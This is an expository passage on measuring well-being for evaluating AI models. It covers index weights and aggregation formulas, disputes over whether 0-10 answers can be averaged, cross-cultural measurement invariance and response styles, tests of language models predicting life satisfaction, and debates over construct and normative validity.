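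These rates also depend on how each indicator is scaled. Suppose life expectancy ranges from 75 to 85 years across countries and household income from $20,000 to $60,000. If the two indicators have equal weight, one year of life expectancy is worth $4,000 of annual income, since each is a tenth of its range. If adding a richer country raises the highest income to $100,000, a year is worth $8,000. Few visitors who set both sliders to 5 will have either figure in mind.

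The flourishing measure's equal weights imply exchange rates between its items, even though it doesn't value them in dollars or years. A one-point step from "poor" towards "excellent" physical health counts as much as a one-point step from worrying about monthly bills all the time towards never worrying. VanderWeele did not derive these rates from evidence about how people would trade one item for another.

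VanderWeele's own view of character is hard to fit into an average. In the booklet he argues that good character makes the other goods genuinely good, and that someone who has done evil and is happy is in a worse state than someone who has done evil and regrets it. But if two wrongdoers differed only in their answers about happiness, the happier one would get the higher score. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because more happiness raises the total whenever its weight is positive. To reflect his view, the formula would have to make the value of happiness depend on character.

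### Who should set the weights?

The OECD's Better Life Index lets people set their own weights for its 11 dimensions. *What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analysed the ratings, then on a scale from 0 to 5, that close to 130,000 visitors to the index's website had shared since 2011. Health received the most weight, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. Income came ninth and civic engagement last. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and women gave more to community. Older visitors cared more about health and safety, and younger ones more about jobs and work-life balance.

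Health also ranks near the top in other research that Balestra and colleagues review, which makes that result more believable. The exact weights are less reliable because visitors chose to come to the site, only 41% were women, and the data could count the same person twice. Visitors also never had to give up one good for another. The site uses only the relative sizes of the ratings, so rating everything 5 was equivalent to rating everything 1, but a visitor could do this without noticing.

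About 4,000 visitors also said how satisfied they were with each dimension of their own lives. For nine of the 11 dimensions, people who were more satisfied tended to give the dimension more weight, although the link was weak. If people value what they already have, a score with self-chosen weights will be somewhat flattering. But they may have more of certain goods because they valued and worked for them, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

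Neary, Doolittle and colleagues (2024), in *Individual values, the social determinants of health, and flourishing*, tested self-chosen weights on the flourishing measure. They asked 280 American medical, nursing and physician assistant students to divide 100% among the six domains. On average, the students gave 20.2% to health and 13.1% to character, compared with 16.7% each under equal weights. The average total barely changed, from 84.0 out of 120 to 83.9, as would be expected when the average weights were nearly equal and the average domain scores were all between 6.3 and 7.6. The weights mattered more for individuals, and the researchers had found in an earlier analysis that the two scoring methods did not agree. A developer comparing large groups might therefore get much the same answer from either method, but an assistant using the scores to advise one person might not.

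Kasparian and Rolland studied how much the choice of weights could change the ranking of the 34 countries then in the Better Life Index. They found that 16 countries could come first under some set of weights. But when they drew more than 430 million sets of weights at random, Canada came first in 47% of them, Australia in 39% and Sweden in 10%. The other 13 came first only with very particular weights. In about half of the pairs of countries they compared, no choice of weights could reverse the order.

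This stability comes from the countries being compared. Two countries keep their order under all weights only when one does at least as well as the other on every dimension, and rich countries with good institutions often do better than others on most things. A developer can't count on the same stability when comparing two versions of an assistant. If one version leaves users more content and the other leaves them with better relationships, the weights determine which scores higher. The developer should at least choose the weights before seeing the data.

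### Averages, geometric means and floors

Even with weights settled, there is more than one way to combine the scores. For example, person A might score 8 in five domains of the flourishing questionnaire and 2 in the sixth, close relationships, while person B scores 6.5 in all six. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean puts person A ahead, 7.0 to 6.5, because five good scores more than make up for one very bad one.

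A geometric mean multiplies the six scores together and takes the sixth root. Person B still gets 6.5, but person A gets about 6.35 and falls behind. The geometric mean also gives more weight to improvements in low scores. Raising relationships from 2 to 3 adds 0.44 to person A's overall score, while raising one of the 8s to 9 adds 0.13. Under the arithmetic mean, either change adds 0.17.

Both belong to a family of formulas that Decancq (2015), in *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality in the OECD Member Countries*, uses to revise the Better Life Index. If *x*ⱼ is a person's score in dimension *j* and *w*ⱼ is its weight, well-being is

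*W* = (Σ *w*ⱼ *x*ⱼ^(1 − β))^(1 / (1 − β))

The number β sets how hard it is for one good to replace another. At β = 0 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as β approaches 1 it gives the geometric mean. As β grows without limit, only the worst score counts, so person A would score 2. With equal weights, persons A and B tie when β is about 0.8. Researchers have to choose β based on how far they think success elsewhere can compensate for having nobody close, because nothing in the questionnaire determines its value.

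The geometric mean also depends on where the scale starts, which is a technical weakness. On a scale that starts at 0, a single 0 makes the whole score 0, however high the other answers are. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 11, person B's lead would shrink to 7.50 against 7.49. If they were numbered from 2 to 12, person A would be ahead. The arithmetic mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a point to every answer raises everyone's average by one point.

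A third option is to set a floor and treat any profile with a domain score below it as unacceptable, whatever the average. A floor of 4 rejects person A's profile and accepts person B's. This rule is non-compensatory, meaning that a gain in one domain cannot make up for a serious loss in another. Such rules can also constrain what an AI system does, as a later section discusses. A floor is easy to explain, but somebody has to choose the number, and it doesn't rank two people who are both above it. It can also miss problems inside a domain. Someone who rates their physical health 8 and their mental health 1 has a health score of 4.5 and passes.

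### Averages across people

Averaging over a population also hides how much people's scores differ. In the Global Flourishing Study, Poland and Brazil both averaged 7.63 on the ten non-financial questions, but the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, was 1.30 in Poland and 1.72 in Brazil. The gap between people who were doing well and people who were doing badly was therefore wider in Brazil.

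A developer who looks only at the average score could miss harm to a minority of users. If a new version raised the scores of 90% of users by 0.3 points and lowered those of the other 10% by 2 points, the average would still rise by 0.07 points. Comparing the share of very low scorers under the old and new versions could reveal the harm.

The Better Life Index loses more information than this, because it starts from national averages for each dimension. Decancq illustrates the loss with two imaginary countries of three people each, which one might call Westland and Eastland. He scores them from 0 to 1 in two dimensions, such as health and income:

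| | Westland | Eastland |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Second person | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Third person | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Both countries have the same average in each dimension, so they would get the same index score. But in Westland the person with the worst health has the highest income, while in Eastland one person has both the worst health and the lowest income. To detect this difference, researchers have to combine each person's scores before averaging across people.

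Decancq's revised index does so and also gives extra weight to people who are badly off. It applies the same kind of formula a second time, across people, replacing β with ε, which sets how much inequality matters. At ε = 0, inequality makes no difference. With β = 0 and ε = 2, Westland scores 0.33 and Eastland 0.21.

Applying this to real countries requires data on every dimension for the same people, which no survey provided for all OECD members. Decancq therefore combined official national averages with the spread of answers in the Gallup World Poll, an international survey. He set β at 1 and ε at 2 and used the average weights of visitors to the OECD's website. He then compared each country's score with what it would be if everyone there had the national average in every dimension. Inequality reduced scores by 36% (Austria) to 71% (Turkey). The United States dropped from first to eighth,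 while Austria rose from thirteenth to second. Decancq's paper is a shorter version of *Towards a Distribution-Sensitive Better Life Index*, which he wrote for the OECD.

These figures are best read as an illustration. The Gallup data had no good measure of housing, work-life balance or civic engagement, so Decancq assumed that everyone in a country was equal in all three. The results also depend heavily on β and ε. When he lowered them to 0.5 and 1, the losses shrank to between 6% and 20%, and the United States was again ahead of Austria. The Westland and Eastland example is more secure, because it shows that national averages can't reveal whether the same people are badly off in several ways at once.

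### Can answers from 0 to 10 be averaged?

All these calculations treat the steps on an answer scale as equal. An average counts a rise from 3 to 4 as much as a rise from 8 to 9. But the answers may be only ordinal, meaning they rank states without showing how far apart they are. If so, a researcher could make some steps larger and others smaller without contradicting the responses.

Changing the spacing between the values assigned to answers can change which group has the higher average, even if the order of the answers stays the same. Suppose half of version A's users rate their life satisfaction at 4 and half at 9, while all of version B's users rate theirs at 6. Version A has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. But people who answer 4 may be so much worse off than the others that 1 would be a fairer value for their answer. With the other values unchanged, version A's average drops to 5 and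 version B leads.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang developed this objection in their 2019 critique. They treat each answer as covering a range of underlying happiness, so two people who both answer 8 may not be equally happy. Researchers who want to compare the average happiness of two groups must then assume something about how happiness is distributed within and beyond those ranges. Bond and Lang re-examined nine prominent topics in happiness research and could reverse the standard result in each by choosing a different distribution that they considered plausible. They conclude that survey answers alone almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average.

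Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied in 2022 with *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, which used about 700,000 observations from surveys that had followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over many years. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the step from 3 to 4 stood for a far bigger change in feeling than the step from 8 to 9, one might expect it to make a far bigger difference to whether people leave. They found no such pattern, and they conclude that people use the numbers consistently even though the scale has no natural units.

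Their evidence makes extreme stretching of the scale less plausible, but it doesn't fully answer Bond and Lang. A straight line between ratings and actions shows that the steps are equal only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with dissatisfaction. If people put up with a fairly bad job for years and leave only when it becomes unbearable, uneven steps in feeling could still produce a straight line. The findings also concern single questions about satisfaction, and most of the flourishing measure's questions are about something else. The next section covers whether different groups of people use the numbers in the same way.

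The developer can check, one question at a time, whether the comparison between versions A and B depends on treating the steps between answers as equal. If, at every point on the scale, a larger share of version B's users give that answer or a better one, B scores higher however the developer spaces the answers, though Bond and Lang's point about differences within each answer would still apply. If a modest change to the spacing reverses which version scores higher, the developer should not declare either of them better on that question.

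## Whether scores can be compared across cultures

Suppose the developer's assistant has Indonesian users who average two points higher on the flourishing measure than its Japanese users. The Indonesian users may be doing better. But the measure may also fit Indonesian ideas of a good life more closely than Japanese ones, a question may have changed meaning in translation, or people in the two countries may choose different numbers to describe similar lives.

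### Goods, translations and answer scales

People tend to score higher on a questionnaire when it asks about goods that their own culture encourages them to pursue. The WHOQOL's importance ratings were only a partial safeguard, because a facet could stay in the questionnaire even if people in seven of the 15 countries cared less about it. The questionnaire may also leave out something that matters a great deal in one country.

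Translation is easier to check. The WHOQOL-BREF already had a Mongolian version, but nobody knew who had written it, and it misrepresented several of the English questions. Bat-Erdene, Tumurbaatar and colleagues made a new one, described in *Validation of the abbreviated version of the World Health Organization Quality of Life in Mongolia* (2023). Three translators worked separately, then merged their versions. After a trial with respondents, two other translators who did not know the original translated the questions back into English so that the researchers could compare the two English versions.

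Back-translation catches wording errors, but people in different cultures can still interpret a faithfully translated question differently. A question about support from friends might suggest a sympathetic listener in one place and a loan in another. Survey designers look for such differences in cognitive interviews, where people explain in their own words what they think a question means.

Even if two people value the same goods and understand a question in the same way, one may rate an ordinary week as a 6 and the other as an 8. The WHOQOL researchers partly addressed this problem when choosing the words for their five-point scales. In each language, they asked people to mark where various words fell on a line between the two extremes, then picked words that landed about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way along. This makes the steps similar across languages, but it can't ensure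 that people in every country are equally willing to call themselves "very satisfied".

### When the same answer means the same thing

Psychometricians study these differences with a simple model of how a person answers a question:

answer = intercept + loading × true level + error

The true level is how well off the person is in the area the question covers. The loading is how much the answer rises when the true level rises by one point, and the intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the true level. Measurement invariance means that people who are equally well off give the same answers, apart from random error, whatever their group. It requires the intercepts and loadings to be the same in each group.

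For example, suppose two groups both have a true level of 7 and a loading of 0.8, but the intercept is 1.0 in one group and 1.8 in the other. The first group's average answer is 1.0 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6, and the second group's is 7.4. The survey shows a gap of 0.8 even though the groups have the same level of well-being. Surveying more people would only make this false gap look more certain, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the difference in intercepts.

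Unequal loadings distort comparisons of change. If the loading is 0.8 in one group and 0.5 in the other, and everyone's true level rises by one point, the first group's score rises by 0.8 and the second group's by 0.5. A developer might wrongly conclude that its assistant had helped the first group more.

Researchers usually test for invariance in three stages, each of which permits more comparisons. Hopwood, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures*, set out what each one allows:

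| Level of invariance | What is the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | Whether the questions form the same domains |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How scores relate to other things, such as income or health |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

To test for scalar invariance, researchers fit the model twice, once with separate intercepts for each group and once with shared intercepts. If the second version fits much worse, at least one question works differently across groups. Often only some questions do, which psychometricians call partial invariance. The effect on average scores depends on how large the differences are and whether they cancel out. If the intercept of one question in the 12-question flourishing measure is 0.8 points higher in one country, that country's average score rises by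 only 0.07 points.

The test can miss a difference that affects every question. Suppose people in one country are modest and rate themselves 0.8 lower on everything. No question stands out, so the model fits well with equal intercepts. The questionnaire could therefore pass the test and still show a false gap in well-being between countries.

Researchers disagree about whether they should have to establish invariance before comparing cultures. Hopwood and colleagues cite critics who would skip this step because they think requiring it holds back cross-cultural research. The critics have a point, because strict invariance is hard to achieve across many countries, and researchers who insisted on it might be able to compare very little. Hopwood and colleagues take a middle position, in which they test for invariance, drop questions if necessary, and treat any remaining differences as information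 about the cultures.

In a survey in Namibia, 1,912 people who spoke Khoekhoe, Oshiwambo or English completed the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The English speakers lived in and around the capital, had higher incomes, and filled in a paper form with statements in the first person. The other two groups answered an interviewer, who put the statements in the second person. So even within one country, a gap in average scores between the English speakers and the others could reflect culture, income or the way they took the survey.

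### Tests of the WHOQOL-BREF

The WHOQOL-BREF has had one of the larger international trials of any well-being questionnaire. *The World Health Organization's WHOQOL-BREF quality of life assessment* (2004) reports on 11,830 adults in 23 countries, some healthy and some being treated for physical or mental illness. The researchers checked whether the answers fell into the four expected domains, whether the questions within each domain correlated, and whether ill people scored lower than healthy people. They concluded that the questionnaire was sound and valid across cultures.

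The social relationships domain was the least reliable. *Assessing Severity of Psychological Distress Among Refugees With the Refugee Health Screener*, which later used the questionnaire, reports the trial's Cronbach's alpha as 0.82 for physical health, 0.81 for psychological health, 0.80 for environment and 0.68 for social relationships. As in the pilot, the last figure is low mostly because the domain has only three questions.

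These results support using the questionnaire within many countries, but they do not show that a score of 60 in one country means the same as a 60 in another. In the example of the two groups with different intercepts, the questions could correlate equally well in both groups, and ill people could score lower than healthy people in both, yet the false gap of 0.8 would remain.

Later studies tested for invariance directly, with discouraging results. *Cross-cultural measurement invariance of the Quality of Life Enjoyment and Satisfaction Questionnaire* reviews several of them. Gibbons and colleagues compared the United Kingdom, Zimbabwe, Russia and India, and found that 75% of the WHOQOL questions they tested worked differently across the four countries. Benítez-Borrego and colleagues found that the WHOQOL-BREF was not invariant across nine Spanish-speaking countries, so a shared language doesn't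 guarantee invariance.

Some researchers doubt that the four domains hold everywhere. *Validation of the WHOQOL-Bref*, a study of the Norwegian population, notes that other teams often had to drop or rescore questions to make the four-domain model fit. Questions from different domains can also correlate so strongly that a single overall domain fits well. If the questions group differently in two countries, researchers cannot safely compare domain scores between them or say which country is better off.

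Bat-Erdene and colleagues conclude from a survey of 301 adults in Ulaanbaatar that their translation allows comparisons between Mongolia and other countries. The four-domain model scored 0.86 for fit, which passed their threshold of 0.80 but not the more usual 0.90. Scalar invariance also failed for the physical health domain between age groups and between people with different employment status. More importantly, they had no data from any other country, so although they could test whether the translation works in Mongolia, they could not test whether its intercepts match those elsewhere.

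Scores from some shorter questionnaires are easier to compare across cultures. Hopwood and colleagues cite a study of the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 65 countries that found strong evidence of metric invariance and good evidence of scalar invariance. This scale has five similar statements about life as a whole, whereas the WHOQOL-BREF covers topics ranging from sleep to transport, and local conditions can affect each answer. For example, the same bus service may seem poor to people in one city and better than expected to people in another.

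### Indonesia and Japan in the Global Flourishing Study

In the first results of the Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele and colleagues published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average on the ten non-financial questions (8.47), followed by Mexico (8.19) and the Philippines (8.11). Japan had the lowest (5.93), below Turkey (6.59) and the United Kingdom (6.88). With the two financial questions included, Indonesia was still first (8.10) and Japan last (5.89).

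The researchers ask readers not to treat the list as a ranking. Translation, the season when people took the survey, and differences in how they understood the questions and the scale could all have affected the results, and the margins of error don't account for any of these. With more than 20,000 Japanese participants, the 95% confidence interval for Japan runs only from 5.91 to 5.96, but it covers only the uncertainty from surveying a sample instead of the whole population. It would be just as narrow if every Japanese participant had marked themselves a point too low.

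The way people took the survey also differed between countries. Gallup relied more on telephone interviews in poorer countries, where internet access is less reliable. People often give more positive answers to an interviewer than to a web form, so this could have raised poorer countries' scores. The economist David Blanchflower criticised the study in 2026, partly for this difference in survey method. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2026) agree in *The design and analysis architecture of the Global Flourishing Study* that the difference probably affected the results. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because the countries differ in many other ways too.

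Some evidence suggests that Japan's low score is at least partly real. VanderWeele and colleagues found the same pattern on questions with only two possible answers, where people who avoid strong answers have no middle to choose. On a scale from 0 to 10, such people might choose numbers near the middle, which would lower a country's average if most people's true level is above the middle. Japan also came last for giving to charity and for helping a stranger in the past month, which are easier to report accurately than a feeling.

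Other evidence suggests that people in different countries judge themselves by different standards. Japan had the lowest self-rated physical health of the 22 countries and Indonesia the highest, although life expectancy is more than ten years longer in Japan. The Japanese population is older, which would explain part of the gap. But people may also compare themselves with those around them, which would give a Japanese 60-year-old a higher standard to meet. Questions with only two answers don't solve this problem, since someone who thinks their health is poor by local standards will still say so.

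Two studies have tested the flourishing measure for invariance. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* compared customers of an American financial company with clothing workers in Mexico, China, Sri Lanka and Cambodia. The five-domain model fitted acceptably in each country, with a fit index of 0.92 in China and 0.98 in Mexico and the United States. The researchers found configural and metric invariance but only partial scalar invariance. The samples do not represent whole countries, and the American participants had different kinds of jobs from the others.

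*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index* used the second wave of the Global Flourishing Study, with 124,993 people in 23 countries. The data supported the six domains well, but for each of the 12 questions, at least one country differed in the intercept, the loading or the amount of random error. The published averages therefore include questions that work differently in different places. With so many participants, though, the test can detect differences too small to matter, so some comparisons between countries may still be valid.

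The intercepts of five of the 12 questions also differed by age, so the same problem arises when comparing generations. In the first wave, average flourishing rose from 7.03 among people in their thirties to 7.36 among those aged 80 or older. Those five intercepts would have to be about 0.8 points higher on average in the oldest group to explain the whole rise, but smaller differences could explain part of it.

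The safest conclusions from the study are about large gaps and about patterns within countries. Only a false gap of more than 2.5 points on every question could explain the whole difference between Indonesia and Japan, but an average shift of 0.14 points could explain the difference between Australia and the United Kingdom. VanderWeele and Johnson have sometimes gone further than their own cautions. In a newspaper article quoted by Harvard Chan School, they wondered whether Sweden could "get to Indonesia" in relationships, community and meaning without losing its wealth. This assumes that Indonesians really have more of these goods and don't just rate them more generously.

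The evidence that countries flourish in different ways is stronger. People in richer countries tend to rate their lives higher but report less meaning in them. A general habit of giving high or low numbers would move both scores in the same direction, so it can't explain this pattern. Differences in how individual questions were translated still could.

Comparing the gaps between groups within each country requires only metric invariance (equal loadings across countries), provided that groups in the same country use the scale the same way. Employed people scored 1.50 points higher than unemployed people in the United States, but only 0.09 points higher in Kenya. A lower loading in Kenya could shrink the gap, but it would have to be about a seventeenth of the American loading to explain the whole difference. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but 0.39 points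 lower in India. Unequal loadings can't explain this reversal, because they change the size of a gap but not its direction.

### Response styles and anchoring vignettes

A response style is a habit of using an answer scale in a certain way, whatever the question. Some people prefer the ends of the scale and others the middle. If someone's true answer is 7.5 and they move it 30% of the way towards a midpoint of 5, they will report about 6.8. Another habit is agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Modesty norms can also make people reluctant to claim that they are happy or good, particularly when talking to an interviewer.

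The flourishing measure has little protection against respondents who tend to agree with any statement. Five of its ten non-financial questions are statements such as "I understand my purpose in life", and agreeing with any of them raises the score. If people in one country rated all five a point too high, their average on the ten questions would rise by 0.5. That would move Spain from fourteenth place to sixth. A questionnaire that mixed positive and negative statements would be less vulnerable, because people who agreed with everything would raise their scores on some questions and lower them on others.

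High reliability doesn't show that scores can be compared across cultures, because response styles can increase Cronbach's alpha. A person who gives similar numbers to every question out of habit makes the answers correlate more strongly. Alpha for the ten questions was 0.94 in Japan and 0.76 in Egypt, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the Japanese results are more trustworthy.

One way to correct for response styles is to have everyone rate the same imaginary people, described in short texts called anchoring vignettes. Suppose a vignette describes Maria, who sees two close friends once a month but has nobody to call in an emergency. Two users both rate their own relationships 6 out of 10, but one rates Maria's 4 and the other rates hers 7. The first user therefore considers their own relationships better than Maria's, and the second considers theirs worse.

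Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 with surveys about political influence in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents. But they also rated the people in the vignettes as having more say, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the order of the two countries reversed.

The method works only if people rate themselves and Maria by the same standard and everyone pictures her situation the same way. Modesty can break the first condition. Someone who plays down their own success but judges other people normally will give Maria an ordinary rating, so the vignette won't reveal that their self-rating is too low. Readers may also fill in the details of her situation differently. Where most adults live with relatives, for example, people may assume that Maria has family at home to help her. Vignettes also make a survey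 longer, since each domain needs its own.

### Different ideas of a good life

None of these corrections would help if a questionnaire left out something important. Invariance tests cover only the questions it includes, so it could pass all of them and still miss much of what people in one country want from life.

The Japanese psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida argued in 2015 that common measures of happiness reflect a Western emphasis on personal achievement and self-esteem. They proposed a scale of interdependent happiness, with statements about whether the people around you are happy too, whether you can do what you want without causing them trouble, and whether your life is about as good as theirs. Someone with a quiet, ordinary life and a contented family could score well on this scale but report only middling life satisfaction.

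The flourishing measure's relationship questions cover whether people are content with their friendships, not whether their friends are doing well. Two equally content people would get the same score even if one had a brother in serious trouble, though on an interdependent view of well-being that person is worse off.

While developing the survey, VanderWeele and colleagues tried to take other cultures into account and received comments from more than 150 scholars. In their 2026 article, they acknowledge that Western perspectives still shaped the questions. They also explain that asking the same questions everywhere makes countries easier to compare but may miss some of what matters most in each one. For example, the full survey asks whether people feel loved or cared for by God or a spiritual force, which makes little sense in traditions without a god, and the 12-question measure has no questions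 about spirituality.

One suggestion is to add questions designed for particular cultures. The WHOQOL already allows this, and Thailand's version includes a question on meditation. A developer could use a common set of questions in every country, add a few local ones, and leave the local answers out of international comparisons.

A user's country is also a crude guide to what they value. Hopwood and colleagues point out that the Oshiwambo speakers in their study belong to a matrilineal society, in which family names and inheritance give women a specific kind of influence, while Khoekhoe speakers come from groups with different histories and customs. An assistant that inferred users' priorities from their living in Namibia would often be wrong. When helping one person with a decision, an assistant can ask what matters to them.

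### Comparing people with themselves

Much of the difficulty disappears when researchers compare a person's answers at two times. By the model, the intercept is the same on both occasions, so it cancels out:

change in answer = loading × change in true level + change in error

In their 2026 article, VanderWeele and colleagues defend the Global Flourishing Study by treating it mainly as 23 linked studies, each of which follows people in one place over several years. If a modest person always rates themselves a point too low, the change in their score is still accurate. Participants also keep the same survey method from year to year, so differences between telephone and web answers should have less effect on changes over time.

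This approach still assumes that each person uses the scale the same way each time. A user who answers in Khoekhoe one month and in English the next might score differently only because the language changed. People can also change their standards over time, which a later section covers.

A developer with users around the world can compare versions A and B within each country. If the developer randomly assigns Japanese users to A or B, both groups should have about the same mix of answering habits, so differences in how Japanese and Indonesian users answer don't affect the gap between the two groups' scores. The same is true in Indonesia. The developer can then average the two countries' gaps.

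Pooling all the users first could produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose the versions are equally good, and users in each country match their national average on the ten questions, 8.47 in Indonesia and 5.93 in Japan. If 80% of version A's users are Indonesian and 80% of version B's are Japanese, A averages 7.96 and B averages 6.44. Version A appears 1.5 points better only because a larger share of its users live in Indonesia.

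The developer should also be careful about using the same cutoff in every country. If it offered extra support to anyone who scored below 5, it would flag many more people in countries where modest answers are common, and could miss people in difficulty where high answers are common. A large drop from a user's earlier score would be a better warning sign.

Comparing the size of an effect across countries is harder. If version B raises scores by 0.3 in Indonesia and 0.2 in Japan, it may have helped Indonesians more, or Japanese scores may rise less for the same improvement. The developer needs evidence of equal loadings to tell which, but not to conclude that B helped in both countries.

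### How well language models predict answers

A developer might hope to avoid surveys by having a language model estimate how satisfied people are from facts about them. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this with data on 64,000 people in 64 countries from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B predict each person's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health, employment and country.

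The models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers from the same survey. All the methods did worst for people with low life satisfaction, who are the users a developer would most want to identify.

The models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for income, health and other personal characteristics, average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. They missed the high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and predicted only slightly low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Three of the four models had larger country-specific errors in places with lower incomes and less internet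 use.

Some of these errors could affect the advice an assistant gives. Life satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than elsewhere, but the models predicted nearly the same relationship everywhere. They also gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had, and three of them gave too much weight to education. An assistant with the same assumptions might encourage someone in a poor country to choose a degree over a better-paid job, when the income would do more for their satisfaction.

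The researchers suggest two causes: the models learned mostly from text produced in rich countries, and they rely on similarity between words. To test the second idea, the researchers gave the models invented research linking life satisfaction to fictional experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion, and then asked about cases in between. The predictions of three models shifted smoothly from one extreme to the other. A person who knew only the two extremes might also guess that the cases in between fell in the middle, which weakens this evidence. Adding research findings from underrepresented countries to the prompt improved predictions substantially, though a gap remained.

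All four models are far behind those available in late 2026, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to what current models can do. But better predictions would not settle whether people in one country are better off than people in another. Pataranutaporn and colleagues judged the models by how closely they matched survey answers, which reflect response styles as well as people's lives. A model could perfectly predict the lower scores that people in Japan tend to give, and we still would not know how much of the difference comes from modesty.

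## What validation proves about a list of goods

Even if Japanese and Indonesian users answered every question in the same way, their scores would show only how much they had of whatever the questionnaire measures. A developer also needs a reason to think more of it is good for users. Researchers often call the WHOQOL and the flourishing measure "validated", which can sound like such a reason.

### A valid scale of social status

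Psychologists could easily build a questionnaire about social status. It might have five statements, such as "People I know look up to me" and "My opinion carries weight", which respondents would rate from 1 to 7.

The researchers would then test it much as they would test a well-being scale. *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes the usual routine, with the Satisfaction with Life Scale as an example. The scale's designers first used factor analysis to check that its five statements measured one thing, and a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the answers. They then found that the scores correlated more strongly with other measures of how people judge their lives than with measures of mood or self-esteem. Among 53 elderly people in Illinois, the scores also correlated with ratings from a long interview about how active and interested in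 learning the participants were, at 0.43, which is adequate by the standards of the field.

The status scale could do at least as well. If its five statements had an average correlation of 0.6, Cronbach's alpha would be 0.88 and one factor would account for 68% of the variation. Friends might agree with respondents about the respondents' standing. Managers would probably score higher than trainees, and scores would rise with income and education but be only weakly related to eyesight. The researchers could fairly call the scale a valid measure of status.

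None of these results would show that status is good for people. Someone can gain status by dropping an unpopular friend or accepting a prestigious job they hate. Status also depends partly on rank, so one person's gain may be another's loss. An assistant that treated the scale as a measure of benefit could give bad advice even if every score were accurate.

If the designers of a status scale renamed it a well-being scale, validation tests might not expose the mistake. People with high status probably tend to have more money, better health and more satisfaction with their lives, and most of us would expect the same of people with high well-being. The tests could still rule out some scales. For example, if people in severe pain scored highest on a supposed well-being scale, researchers would have good reason to reject it.

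### Why correlations do not settle the matter

Alexandrova and Haybron accept construct validation in principle. In their account, a measure should start from a plausible theory of what it measures, people's answers should fit together as the theory predicts, and the scores should agree with other knowledge. They compare this to the history of the thermometer, in which scientists had no independent way to check temperature and so improved their instruments and their theory together. But they think psychologists who study well-being rely on statistics and neglect the theory, a practice they call "theory avoidant".

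One complaint about validation is that almost any pattern of correlations can seem plausible. Two measures might both correlate with money, relationships, health, education and work, but relationships matter more than money on measure A, and money matters more on measure B. Common sense supports both, since people say that money buys happiness and also that it doesn't. Both measures could therefore pass as valid, even if only A is right.

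Some researchers prefer questions about life as a whole to questions about feelings, because the answers track income, freedom and the quality of government more closely. But if hedonists are right, well-being may not depend much on such circumstances. Alexandrova and Haybron also cite a 2010 study by Ed Diener and colleagues in which feelings were more closely related than evaluations of life as a whole to whether people had been treated with respect, had friends to count on or had learned something new. To decide which measure is better, researchers need a view about which of these things matter most to well-being.

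Alexandrova and Haybron's other complaint is that statistics can determine what goes into a questionnaire. The designers of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a 20-word mood questionnaire, used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. They kept "attentive" and "alert" but not joy or peace of mind. A calm, contented person who rarely feels excited could get a low score for positive mood. Alexandrova and Haybron also object that anxiety is missing, which is less convincing because the questionnaire includes "nervous" and "jittery".

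They don't try to establish how common these failures are. The criticism applies only partly to the WHOQOL, because its researchers held focus groups first and used statistics only later, to drop questions such as "How happy are you?"

Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess "normative validity", which is how well a measure reflects what is important about the thing it measures. At a minimum, it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being treats what it measures as important. This test raises some doubt about the status scale. A hedonist would value status only for the pleasure it brings, and philosophers' lists of goods are more likely to include friendship or achievement. But a desire theorist could count status as a benefit to anyone who wants it badly enough, so a scale can pass the minimum test and still be controversial.

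### Theories for particular groups

Researchers who are asked to consult philosophy have to decide which philosophy to use. Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, argues that the standard theories are too general to help much. They concern a person's life as a whole, whereas researchers usually ask about something narrower. A close friend who asks Mo how he is doing may mean his whole life, but a doctor who asks him at a check-up means his health.

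Alexandrova therefore recommends "mid-level" theories, which describe what well-being consists in for a certain kind of person in certain circumstances. One of her examples is a malnourished toddler with Down's syndrome, just adopted from an orphanage. A specialist would look at whether he is gaining strength, learning to trust people and starting to play. These questions are right for him at that stage but would be a poor test of an adult's well-being. Alexandrova also worked with the public health researcher Ramesh Raghavan on a theory of child well-being, which holds that childhood should both prepare children for adult life and be good while it lasts.

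On this approach, a developer would need a theory of well-being suited to the assistant's purpose. For a tutoring assistant, the theory might emphasise learning, confidence and time for friends. For an assistant that helps people who care for sick relatives, sleep and respite would matter more. The WHOQOL's items on sleep and social support would suit the carers better than the students. A suitable theory is harder to find for a general-purpose assistant, because its users have little in common.

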